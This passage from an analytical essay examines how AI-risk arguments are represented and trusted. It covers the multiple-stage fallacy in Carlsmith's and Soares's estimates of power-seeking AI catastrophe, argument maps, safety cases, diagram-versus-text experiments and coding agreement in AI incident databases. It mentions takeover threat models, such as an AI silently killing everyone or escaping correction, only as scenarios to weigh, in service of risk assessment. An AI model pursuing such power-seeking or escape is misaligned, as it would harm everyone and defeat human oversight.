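Once Trump has passed four stages, he is almost certainly a strong candidate (probability 0.98), so his chance of passing the last two is about 0.79, close to the market odds. Silver needed the probability of each stage *given* that Trump had passed the earlier ones. He surely knew this, but as Arbital points out, it is hard to imagine being surprised four times and change your mind as much as you really would.

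The fallacy has other causes too. People are reluctant to assign any step a probability as high as 95%, so each extra step lowers the final estimate, and a motivated sceptic can always think of more steps. There may also be ways to reach the outcome without going through every step. For example, Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.

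Nate Soares of MIRI applies the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the result drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. When Soares tried the method himself, he got 77% with the argument in three steps and 69% with the same argument in six.

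Soares thinks Carlsmith also attached the conjunctions to the wrong outcome. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that survival requires several separate things to go right (an AND gate): a strategy for using AI that prevents global destruction, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that can manage the deployment safely. On this view, ruin needs an OR gate, because any one failure is enough. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also uses an OR gate for an earlier link, since any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, might be enough for an AI to outperform people quickly. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *Mental Model*, make the general point with the example of a nuclear reactor. It malfunctions if any essential component fails, so failure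 can be likely even when each component is reliable.

As an illustration, Soares lists three conditions for humanity to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Estimates of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, though he adds that these aren't his own figures. Someone can thus sound equally cautious about every step and arrive at either a 5% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

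Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. He also tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%. That is a weak check, because he was already used to the six premises and adjusted his numbers to be consistent.

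His better reply is that some arguments really do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you'll win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. Where a hidden factor links the steps, the author should make that factor a premise, such as "Trump is a very effective campaigner". Soares's three conditions also need an argument, since there must be some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare. Barrett and Baum left open whether every condition is needed when they labelled a gate in their fault tree "AND/OR?", and only an argument can settle that question.

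Explicit steps also allow a critic to point to the error. Here are both men's estimates for the three-premise version:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones, once deployed, cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |

Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about what happens after deployment, so an argument between them would be most useful there. Soares explains his view in prose. He thinks few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, so the world will probably get no warning first. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this view and had been thinking about revising premise 5.

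The multiple-stage objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the 5%, but not to stop listing steps. Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed" and recommends that nobody use it, but readers could work out where Silver went wrong only because he published the steps behind his 2%.

### What prose hides

An author who writes in continuous prose doesn't have to list the steps, and can skip one without anybody noticing. Carlsmith finds one common argument for caution about AI "suggestive, but far from airtight". It says that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should hesitate to build something more intelligent than themselves. The argument reads smoothly, but chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, while people can control much of how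 they build AI. If the author had to put "more intelligent species control the fate of less intelligent ones" in its own box, someone would probably think of the mouse counterexample sooner.

Terms can also change meaning between paragraphs. Carlsmith notes that people use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for human-level performance, for an ability to learn, or for a particular way of building systems. He defines APS systems partly to avoid this ambiguity. Soares then replaces them with his own concept, roughly AI systems that can think long and deeply enough to be dangerous, and warns that the switch might explain some of the apparent disagreement. Few writers give such a warning, but a schema with one definition per term would at least make the substitution visible.

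Vivid detail causes a different problem, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Conjunction Fallacy in Business Decisions* describes Kahneman and Tversky's "Linda problem", in which people think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

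Stories about AI can also make a detailed scenario seem more likely than a general one that includes it. Soares mentions, as one example among many, an AI that makes nanomachines, lets them spread silently into everyone's blood, and then kills everyone at once. This cannot be more probable than "an AI kills everyone", though some readers will find it easier to believe. The detail helps readers who can't see how such a thing could happen at all, but each added detail lowers the probability of that exact story. If a plan has five steps, and each is 70% likely to succeed once the earlier ones have, the plan has a 17% chance of working.

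Readers therefore tend to overrate the probability of a chain of events when it is told as a story, and to underrate it when they multiply a series of cautious probabilities. According to Arbital, people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may even find this kind of multiple-stage argument more persuasive, presumably because they have learned to distrust long chains.

A long text is also slow to read. Carlsmith later cut his report to less than half its length for the book *Essays on Longtermism*. The shorter version helps new readers, but a critic who wants to know whether he has answered a particular objection may still have to read the long one.

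### Argument maps and safety cases

An argument map keeps the reasons and objections but gives each a box. Part of Carlsmith's case for premise 3 would look like this:

```
        Safe APS systems are much harder to build than
        unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy
              ^                              ^
              | supports                     | opposes
              |                              |
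   Developers select systems        Liability and regulation
   by behaviour and don't           make doubtful systems
   directly control objectives      unattractive

^

| opposes

|
                                    Less cautious companies
                                    may deploy them anyway
```

A critic can attach a new objection to the box on the map that it concerns, and anyone can see which objections have no reply. The map would have shown the gap in the argument from chimpanzees. However, a "supports" link can stand for anything from a proof to a hint, and the map doesn't show how much of the objection remains after the reply. Carlsmith judged that quite a lot of it remained, which is one reason his estimate is 40% and not higher.

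A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants, among other things, and often draw them in a notation that separates claims, the arguments that connect them, and evidence. (Another common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, calls the claims "goals" and the evidence "solutions", and has extra boxes for context and assumptions.) A small one for Uber's face check might be:

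```
  CLAIM: Drivers don't lose accounts through the software's errors
    |
  ARGUMENT: An account closes only if a reviewer also sees no match
    |
    +-- CLAIM: A person reviews every mismatch
    |     EVIDENCE: Review logs
    |
    +-- CLAIM: Reviewers catch the software's errors
          EVIDENCE: Tests with selfies of known drivers
```

The second lower claim is the useful one because it covers mistakes by reviewers. The causal graph of Manjang's case had no node for such a mistake, although Uber told the tribunal that he lost his access because of human error. Whoever wrote this safety case would have to claim that the reviewers are reliable and provide evidence for it. If the only evidence were a training manual, an auditor would see at once that it wasn't enough.

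The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants the system approved. An argument map has a place for objections, but a basic safety case contains only what supports the top claim, so an outsider has to look for what is missing. The notation also doesn't show whether the evidence is strong enough. Tests with well-lit selfies would fill the box above but show little about drivers in bad light. Someone still has to explain, in sentences, why the tests resemble real use.

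### Scenarios first, estimates afterwards

All these formats can represent only dangers that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main limit on assessing advanced AI, because many possible harms have never happened and nobody has imagined them yet. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would start again with new scenarios.

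Their model for this is an exercise that American insurers already do for terrorism. In the 2024 version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the instructions specify the strength of the explosive and the direction of the wind. Each insurer estimates its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, so insurers can't base these estimates on past claims.

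In the simplest version of their mathematics, catastrophes arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss by time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI failures of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, or $100 million a year. A scenario team then describes a failure that nobody has seen, and underwriters expect it once in 500 years at a cost of $100 billion. That adds $200 million a year, so an analyst who used only past failures would have reported a third of the expected loss.

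Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to remain independent of each other. This is sensible, because someone who has spent weeks making a scenario convincing is likely to be convinced by it. They also think the process could reduce exaggerated fears, since a frightening story with an implausible structure would get a low probability.

Asking for "thick" scenarios, full of causes and possible countermeasures, brings back the problem of vivid detail. An underwriter needs to know the street corner and the wind to calculate the losses from a bomb, but the probability of an attack matching those details is practically zero. The useful estimate is therefore for the whole class of similar attacks, and the underwriter has to decide what counts as similar. Having underwriters make their estimates independently doesn't help much, because they all read the same gripping story.

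They also recommend analysing several kinds of risk in parallel, which matters for choosing interventions. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) explains that a measure that makes one scenario less likely can make another more likely. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it would also concentrate power. An underwriter who had only the misuse scenario would see the benefit of the restriction and miss the added risk.

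## Do people reason better from a diagram or from text?

Modellers and defenders of prose disagree partly about how people read diagrams. Modellers expect people to trace consequences more easily in a diagram than in text, while defenders of prose expect people who see only the diagram to misjudge the claims it represents. Psychologists have tested some of these expectations, mostly with questions about diets, savings and imaginary machines.

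Someone reading a risk assessment may want to understand what its author claims, judge whether the claim is right, or decide what to do. A format could help with one of these but not the others. Most of the experiments concern decisions.

### Understanding what is claimed

Puzzles about invented worlds are a good test of how well people read a format, because nobody can answer them from prior knowledge. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) gave three such puzzles to 586 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, presenting the causal facts as text or as a diagram. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

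| Puzzle | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Which switches make a conveyor belt run fastest? | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| Which coloured lights make one of two robots play the most music? | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Whose mind should you zap to make the alien Ogg think of ice cream? | 78.6% | 70.2% |

The differences were statistically significant for the robots and the aliens, but not for the conveyor belt. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a drawing makes it easier to pick out the relevant links when there are many, as in the robot puzzle.

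In the alien puzzle, each alien in a chain passes a thought to the next with 90% reliability. Zapping the alien just before Ogg therefore works 90% of the time, while zapping the one before that works only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Yet 23% of people given the diagram chose an earlier alien, compared with 17% of those given the text. A diagram may make the start of a chain look like the natural place to act.

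Diagrams may also have less of an advantage when their variables have a real-world meaning. In a dissertation on formal causal models, Mason asked people to find causal paths, identify causes and effects, and suggest other explanations for a relationship. Those who saw diagrams with abstract variables did better on most tasks than everyone else. When the variables had a real-world meaning, people with diagrams did about as well as people with text. The variables in a graph of AI risk have real-world meanings, so the result for abstract diagrams is a poor guide to how well people would reason from such a graph.

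Most published graphs come with some explanation, so few people have to choose between a diagram and text. *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment in which 134 people answered questions about causal networks of up to 12 nodes, each labelled with a letter. Everyone saw a drawing of the network, and some also got a written account of how changes spread through it. Those with the written account gave more correct answers than people with only the drawing, but took an average of 23.6 seconds longer over each pair of questions. Overall, only 52% of answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. No group had the text alone, so the experiment can't show whether readers of the text still needed the drawing.

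In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed 240 participants the same causal graphs, about private tutoring and interest rates, but varied the accompanying text. Half read a direct explanation, and half read a story with invented characters and the same causal facts. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the story could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the odds. A second analysis of the same answers gave a ratio of 1.89, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. Because the advantage depends on the choice of analysis, it is weak evidence that the story helped.

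Their smaller study is more useful for designing a risk report. In it, 24 people could switch freely between a graph, an explanation and a story. They generally used the graph and the numbers for the overall structure, then turned to the text when an arrow's direction was unclear, a mechanism was unfamiliar or several paths competed. Afterwards they checked their conclusions against another form. Each arrow in an AI-risk graph should therefore link to the paragraph that contains the argument for it, since readers will probably want that paragraph for some arrows and not others.

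### Deciding what to do

Zheng and colleagues also asked people for advice on everyday problems. In one, Jane has just started college and wants to avoid gaining weight. She can walk for half an hour every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television, and the expected answer is the diet. In another, Bob has diabetes and is meeting friends at a hamburger restaurant, where the best choice is a chicken salad followed by a bike ride. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues later put four questions of this kind to 337 people and asked them to explain their answers (*Causal information changes how we reason*, 2025). The table shows the share of correct answers in both papers.

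| Question | People | No causal information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight | 1,718 | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Jane's weight, repeated | 567 | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Bob's dinner, people without diabetes | 559 | 69.9% | Not tested | 86.6% |
| Bob's dinner, repeated | 320 | 66.9% | Not tested | 86.6% |
| Four health and finance questions | 337 | 61.6% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

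On familiar topics, people did worse with causal information than without it, whether it came as text or as a diagram. In both large comparisons, the difference between text and diagram was small enough that it could be due to chance. On the less familiar question about Bob, the diagram raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that diagrams help people without experience of a topic and hinder people with it. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests mainly on comparisons between topics that differ in more than familiarity. In the direct test, people with diabetes scored 61.5% on Bob's question without a diagram and 50.0% with one, but there were only 23 of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

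Another question in the 2020 paper concerned a real decision, how a man could lower his risk of diabetes, and people did better on it with a diagram than with text. Depending on how much they thought they knew about the subject, 64% to 78% answered correctly with a diagram and 49% to 59% with text. On a question about retirement savings in the same experiment, people did about equally well with either format, and worse than people given no information. Anyone who claims that one format is better would need to explain why the result changed with the question.

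The explanations that Kleinberg and colleagues collected show why familiar topics are difficult. People considered side effects, the difficulty of each option and their own preferences, which the diagram left out. One person rejected the correct answer, medication for high blood pressure, because "we're overmedicating people". Another thought that exercising three times a week was easier than eating healthily every day. The researchers marked such answers wrong, though the reasons for them were not foolish. On familiar topics, "accuracy" partly measures whether people set aside what they know and accept the researchers' model. A safety researcher who disagreed with a graph of AI risk would also score poorly on such a test, even if the graph was wrong.

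### How much should a diagram show?

Published causal graphs tend to be large. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested whether people can use them. They drew diagrams with 12 nodes for each of 12 topics, such as buying a house or raising money for charity, and then cut each one down to the path that led to the correct answer. These are the results of an experiment with 400 people:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
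|---|---|
| No diagram | 54.0% |
| Full diagram, 12 nodes | 58.6% |
| Only the relevant path | 74.6% |
| The relevant path and two more nodes | 63.3% |

Adding two nodes to the diagram removed more than half of the benefit, even though the researchers had chosen them to help rule out a wrong answer. In another experiment, people got 81% right when the full diagram showed the relevant path in orange, compared with 65% without the colour. So they mostly had trouble finding the relevant part, which colour can solve without hiding the rest.

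However, somebody had to know the correct answer before they could cut or colour the diagram. Readers of the short version mostly had to match a node to one of four options. The people who most need a graph of AI risk are trying to find out which path matters, and the people who drew it may disagree about that.

In one of Kleinberg and Marsh's questions, a man called Daniel could add vegetables to his recipes, which acts directly on his diet, or skip the television commercials that tempt him to eat badly. They counted neither answer as simply correct. With no diagram, 96% of people chose the vegetables and 1% the commercials. With the full diagram, the figures were 85% and 12%. With a short diagram that showed only the chain from commercials to diet to weight, they were 55% and 44%. The short diagram changed many people's choices by leaving things out, without saying anything false. A company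 could influence a regulator in the same way by publishing only the part of a risk graph that leads back to its users' behaviour. Colouring a path in the full diagram had a similar but smaller effect, and a suspicious reader could still look at the other paths.

In most of these questions the wrong options were fairly obvious, such as getting takeaway pizza to lose weight. AI-risk decisions are usually between measures that would all help somewhat. In *Treating symptoms or root causes*, Müller (2026) gave 47 people in Dresden a task of this sort about trimming horses' hooves. An overgrown part of a hoof can tear the tissue beside it, and bacteria then infect the tear. The possible treatments are to disinfect the infected spot, shorten the overgrown part, or trim a different part of the hoof, where the problem began. Disinfecting treats only the symptom, and the infection soon returns.

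All 47 participants saw five levels of information, each with a different hoof problem. With no causal information, 25 chose to treat the symptom. When a diagram showed only whether each measure helped or harmed, 18 did, and with each of the three more detailed kinds of diagram, 22 did. Two people chose the most distant root cause with no information and 11 chose it with the most detailed diagram, but the number treating the symptom fell by only three. The number choosing a useless or harmful measure fell more, from five with no information to zero with the most detailed diagram, and it was already zero with the simplest one.

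Some participants told Müller that they mainly checked whether an arrow meant "helps" or "harms", or preferred the option with only one step because it looked most direct. They may also have had a better reason. The diagram described how such infections usually develop, but nobody had told them that this hoof was overgrown, whereas the infection was certainly there. A regulator looking at a graph in which haste weakens two safeguards has the same problem, because the graph is not evidence that this developer is in a hurry. Müller's experiment shows the limits of diagrams, but it had no group that read text, so it doesn't show that prose would do better.

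### Judging whether a claim is right

In all these experiments the diagram was correct by design, or the answer key assumed it was, so people did well by using it. With AI risk, readers often need to decide whether to believe the diagram at all, and a test with only correct diagrams can't measure how well they do that.

A diagram can change how confident people are in their answers. When Zheng and colleagues repeated Bob's question, the share of people without diabetes who felt very confident rose from 42% to 69% with the diagram. Their answers had improved too, so the added confidence was justified. The experiment gives some reason to worry that a tidy but mistaken diagram would make people equally confident, though this is unknown. On the familiar question about Jane, the diagram lowered the share who felt very confident from 83% to 70%. Answers also got worse, which makes it harder to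 see the drop as healthy doubt.

Readers can check a diagram by looking for what they expected to find in it. Kleinberg and Marsh mention earlier work in which people trusted a causal model less when it left out something they expected, and more when it left out something they hadn't expected. This check catches familiar omissions, but someone who has never thought about haste won't notice that it is missing from a graph of the two safeguards, and may prefer the simpler graph.

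Müller describes an encouraging study in which clinicians and novices had to decide which symptoms would be most useful for judging whether a patient had a mental disorder. Both groups had concentrated on closely related symptoms that gave them much the same information, but with a causal diagram they looked at symptoms from different causal chains. An auditor choosing among safety tests faces a similar choice. The auditor will learn more from testing five weaknesses once each than from testing one weakness five times, and a graph can show which tests overlap.

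Argument maps should be the best format for judging a claim, since they show the reasons and objections. *Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* gives three reasons to expect a benefit: a map keeps a record that gives debaters time to think, combines words with a spatial layout, and arranges the material in a hierarchy. The last two are mostly reasons to expect that people will learn and remember an argument better. But a student can remember every box on a map of Carlsmith's third premise and still not notice that a "supports" link is weak, so testing recall is a poor substitute for testing whether people can find faults. A fair comparison of drawn and written safety cases would likewise have to include some cases with known flaws and count how many of those flaws reviewers find.

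### Building a diagram

Many modellers would say that a graph mainly benefits the people who draw it, because they have to decide what each arrow means. Kleinberg and colleagues mention an experiment with legal evidence in which some participants drew causal models and updated them after hearing each side, while others only described the evidence. Those who drew models gave different reasons for their verdicts and preferred simpler explanations. Drawing changed how they reasoned but did not necessarily improve it, since a simple explanation of a legal case can be wrong.

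The largest effort to test such methods on serious work was CREATE, a programme of IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, structured techniques can reveal the logic beneath an analysis and identify unstated assumptions. Four teams developed software for groups of analysts. One team had people build causal Bayesian networks (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020, *Individuals vs. BARD*). Another built SWARM, a platform on which groups wrote reports together in prose (Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020, *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*).

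These experiments are closer to AI risk than questions about hamburgers, because analysts also have to weigh incomplete evidence and write down what they conclude. But the methods changed several things at once:

| Experiment | New method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BARD in groups | Small groups build Bayesian networks, with special training and report templates | People work alone |
| BARD for individuals | One person uses the BARD software and its training | One person gets general training in probabilistic reasoning |
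| SWARM | Groups of professional analysts reason and write on a shared platform | The analysts use their organisation's usual methods |

BARD's groups also used the Delphi technique, as MIT's expert panel did. If such a group solves more problems than someone working alone, the cause could be the network, the colleagues, the training or the template. The experiment in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* is a better test because it rules out the colleagues. Training could still explain a difference, since one group learned to use the software and to model problems with it, while the other had only a general course.

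Scoring can cause a similar problem. In that experiment, people earned marks for answering the questions, explaining their answers, and giving background information, such as how reliable and independent the sources were. A course that reminds people to discuss their sources could raise that score without any diagram. The researchers sensibly planned to compare scores on the probability questions separately.

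Comparing BARD's results with SWARM's wouldn't settle whether networks beat prose, because the two teams used different participants, tasks and comparisons. A third CREATE team, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018), report that a light structure worked better for analysts than a rigid one, which is the CREATE finding most relevant to people who design schemas. It fits the complaint that compulsory fields force people to classify things before they understand them. However, intelligence analysts do different work from cataloguers, and a database can't make every field optional if people need to count its entries.

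### What a trial with AI-risk material would need

None of these experiments used material about AI risk. Most participants were students or people who answer online surveys, and they spent minutes on questions with known answers. People who assess AI risk may spend weeks on a report, can look things up, and often have strong opinions before they start.

Some of the results should still apply to AI risk. An official who is new to the subject resembles the people without diabetes, so a small diagram of the problem she is working on will probably help her, but giving her all of MTAIR without guidance probably won't. The evidence about specialists is much weaker, though the clinicians' results are a reason not to assume that diagrams would hinder specialists.

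Experimenters can't mark a participant's decision right or wrong, because nobody knows which intervention would most reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Understanding is easier to score, because the person who wrote an analysis can say what it claims. Judgement can also be scored if the experimenters deliberately put mistakes in the analysis.

A useful trial would give each group the same short analyses of AI risk in a different form: prose, a typed record, a causal graph, or a graph with prose. None of the experiments above tested typed records, although the largest AI-risk collections consist of them. To keep the content equal, the trial could follow Deng and colleagues, who made a list of causal facts for each topic, produced both kinds of text from it, and kept the lengths within 10% of each other. For AI risk, the list would also have to include the qualifications, because defenders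 of prose object to losing them. Every group should have equally long training in causal reasoning and practice with its own format.

Each participant would then do three things:

- **Understand:** answer questions about the analysis, such as whether a 40% estimate refers to all AI systems or only to those that someone deploys.
- **Judge:** look for planted faults, such as a missing common cause or a test result that "could not rule out" a danger and turns up later as proof of it. The score should also count sound claims that people wrongly reject.
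- **Decide:** divide a safety budget for a simulated developer whose probabilities the experimenters have set. In the example with haste, removing the haste did far more good than hiring better overseers, so there is a best answer.

To separate the effects of building from those of reading, some participants would make their own record, graph or text from the source documents, and the experimenters would give the result to someone new. If people who built graphs did well and the new readers of those graphs did badly, the benefit would come from drawing the graph rather than from reading it.

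Suppose 60% of prose readers find a certain fault and 70% of graph readers do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, such a trial would need about 350 people in each group. With 50 specialists in each, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more. Asking each person about many faults would help. The experimenters should also analyse specialists and newcomers separately, because averaging the two could hide opposite effects.

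Modellers should expect graph readers to find more of the missing common causes, and defenders of prose should expect text readers to catch more of the overstated findings. If both predictions are right, people given a graph and prose should do best, provided they have time to read both. Every group should have the same time limit, because an assessor with a deadline may not have extra time to read a second format.

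## How far can the categories and the numbers be trusted?

The experimenters in such a trial would know which claims were wrong because they would have planted the errors, but real databases and graphs don't come with a list of their errors. A reader who sees the label "Unintentional" or a probability of 0.28 can't tell from the format whether it rests on months of measurement or on one person's impression. Critics of structured formats worry that a filled-in field makes weak knowledge look more certain than it is.

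### Do two people choose the same category?

One way to test a category without an answer key is to have a second person code the same items without seeing the first person's labels. If the two often disagree, the labels depend partly on who did the coding. The usual measures of inter-coder agreement correct for chance, since two people labelling at random would still agree sometimes.

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into accidents and misuse:

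| | B says accident | B says misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says accident | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A says misuse | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents. But if each had handed out 70 "accident" labels and 30 "misuse" labels at random, they would have agreed on a proportion of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

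κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one category is rare. If each coder had found only ten cases of misuse, with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 80 of the 100 incidents. Chance agreement would be 0.82, so kappa would be slightly negative, which is fair because they would not have agreed on any case of misuse.

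Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two coders. Krippendorff suggests drawing firm conclusions only from values above 0.80, and tentative ones from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

Researchers have measured agreement between raters for several sets of AI incidents. Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children and checked agreement on a random sample of 150 (*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 2026). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues had raters decide whether incidents matched a precisely worded question (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Two researchers judged which work tasks an AI system had affected (*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, 2026). Engineers assigned each technical failure to one of four root causes (*Enhancing reliability in AI inference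 services*, 2025).

| What the coders decided | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause of a technical failure | κ = 0.89 | *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* |
| Work tasks affected | κ = 0.89 | *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* |
| Type of harm to a child | α = 0.73 | Jiao and colleagues |
| Does the incident match a question about chatbots? | κ = 0.68 | Mengesha and colleagues |
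| How the system failed | α = 0.67 | Jiao and colleagues |
| Was a worse outcome plausible? | κ = 0.58 | Jiao and colleagues |
| Does the incident match a question about injury or damage by autonomous vehicles? | κ = 0.56 | Mengesha and colleagues |

Some of these samples are small. The engineers compared labels for only 31 incidents, and three or four people rated each of Mengesha and colleagues' questions. Still, it makes sense that engineers who use a rulebook to classify their own service's failures agree well, and that people who have to work out from news reports why a system failed, or what might have happened, agree less.

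Raters can disagree even when the question is precise. On autonomous vehicles, they agreed fairly well about whether the right kind of vehicle was involved (0.67) and better about whether the right kind of harm occurred (0.80). They agreed less on the whole question than on either part. An incident counts only if both are true, so a disagreement about either one can lead to different answers.

A single coefficient also doesn't show where the coders disagree. Jiao and colleagues' main finding is that harm to children occurs mostly alongside failures of deployment, governance and use, not defects in the model. This finding depends on the labels with an alpha of 0.67, and they call it provisional. But their coders had most trouble separating violations of social norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Such mistakes would rarely lead a coder to label a governance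 failure as a model defect, so the contrast with model defects is probably more reliable than any ranking of the other causes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, spent two years annotating the AI Incident Database for harm. Two people classified each incident independently, and others reviewed the result. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but didn't remove them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Intangible harm was especially difficult to classify, because an annotator may never learn whether, for example, a biased recommendation changed anybody's mind.

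Only one person coded each row of the MIT repository, so nobody can calculate a kappa, which measures agreement between coders. Slattery and colleagues admit that this leaves room for error and personal bias. They also point to a distortion caused by the coding rule. The coder followed each source's wording, so a sentence that began "the model generates" counted as a risk caused by AI, even if its author blamed the developers. In the April 2025 edition, AI is the cause in 70% of the rows on unfair discrimination and humans in 15%. A second coder who followed the same rule would have produced the same misleading percentage.

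### What happens when people count the labels

Totals can mislead even when every label is correct, because most incidents never become records. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope.

Differences at each stage multiply. Suppose that two kinds of harm each happen 1,000 times, and that each case must pass all six stages to reach the database. The chances used here are invented. If shocking answers from an American chatbot have an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 262 of them reach the database (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.262). If unfair credit scores in a country where few people speak English have a 40% chance, about four do. Halving the chance at each stage therefore divides the total by 64 (2⁶).

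Much of what the databases record depends on press coverage. Richards and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, which prefer surprising or controversial cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that the databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that accumulates, such as the slow devaluation of artists' work. They also miss what people conceal, such as students' unauthorised use of chatbots.

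Counts can also mislead about trends, even when the reporting is good, because they don't account for how much a technology is used. US manufacturers must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator. Reported crashes involving injury or damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

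One record may also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find records of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that these represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, presumably because one of the 2025 records concerned a company's statement about its users. The number of records therefore grew sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations grew more than five-thousandfold.

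The MIT Incident Tracker also distorts the counts by filing each incident under one risk domain. For example, 80 incidents might include 60 that involve fraud and 50 that involve false information, with 30 involving both. If the classifier puts those 30 under fraud, the chart shows 60 cases of fraud and 20 of false information. If it puts them under false information, the chart shows 30 and 50, and false information looks like the larger problem. Jiao and colleagues record one primary failure per incident, which has a similar effect. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders recorded an unreliable system as the primary failure. They also noted that nobody had been required to confirm the alert, but the totals leave that failure out, so anyone who used them to argue for human review would understate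 the case.

This defect is easy to fix, because a database can give an incident several labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* already does this for types of harm, and warns that the counts overlap as a result. Allowing several labels makes a chart more accurate, although its percentages no longer add up to 100.

Comparing incident counts with expert opinion gives some idea of how far to trust either. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near-misses, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. The incident data were uninformative about three of the 20 risks. The low agreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong, because experts may worry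 about attacks that have yet to happen, and databases may miss attacks that companies keep quiet.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities on a causal graph about advanced AI mostly come from asking people. A careful interviewer first agrees with the expert on what counts as the event and by what date. She then asks for a low and a high value before the best guess, because people who start with a single figure tend to stay close to it. She may also test the expert on questions with known answers. If the expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, she can widen them or give that expert less weight. These tests work well for engineers who estimate how often pumps fail, but few resolved questions resemble "a misaligned AI escapes correction".

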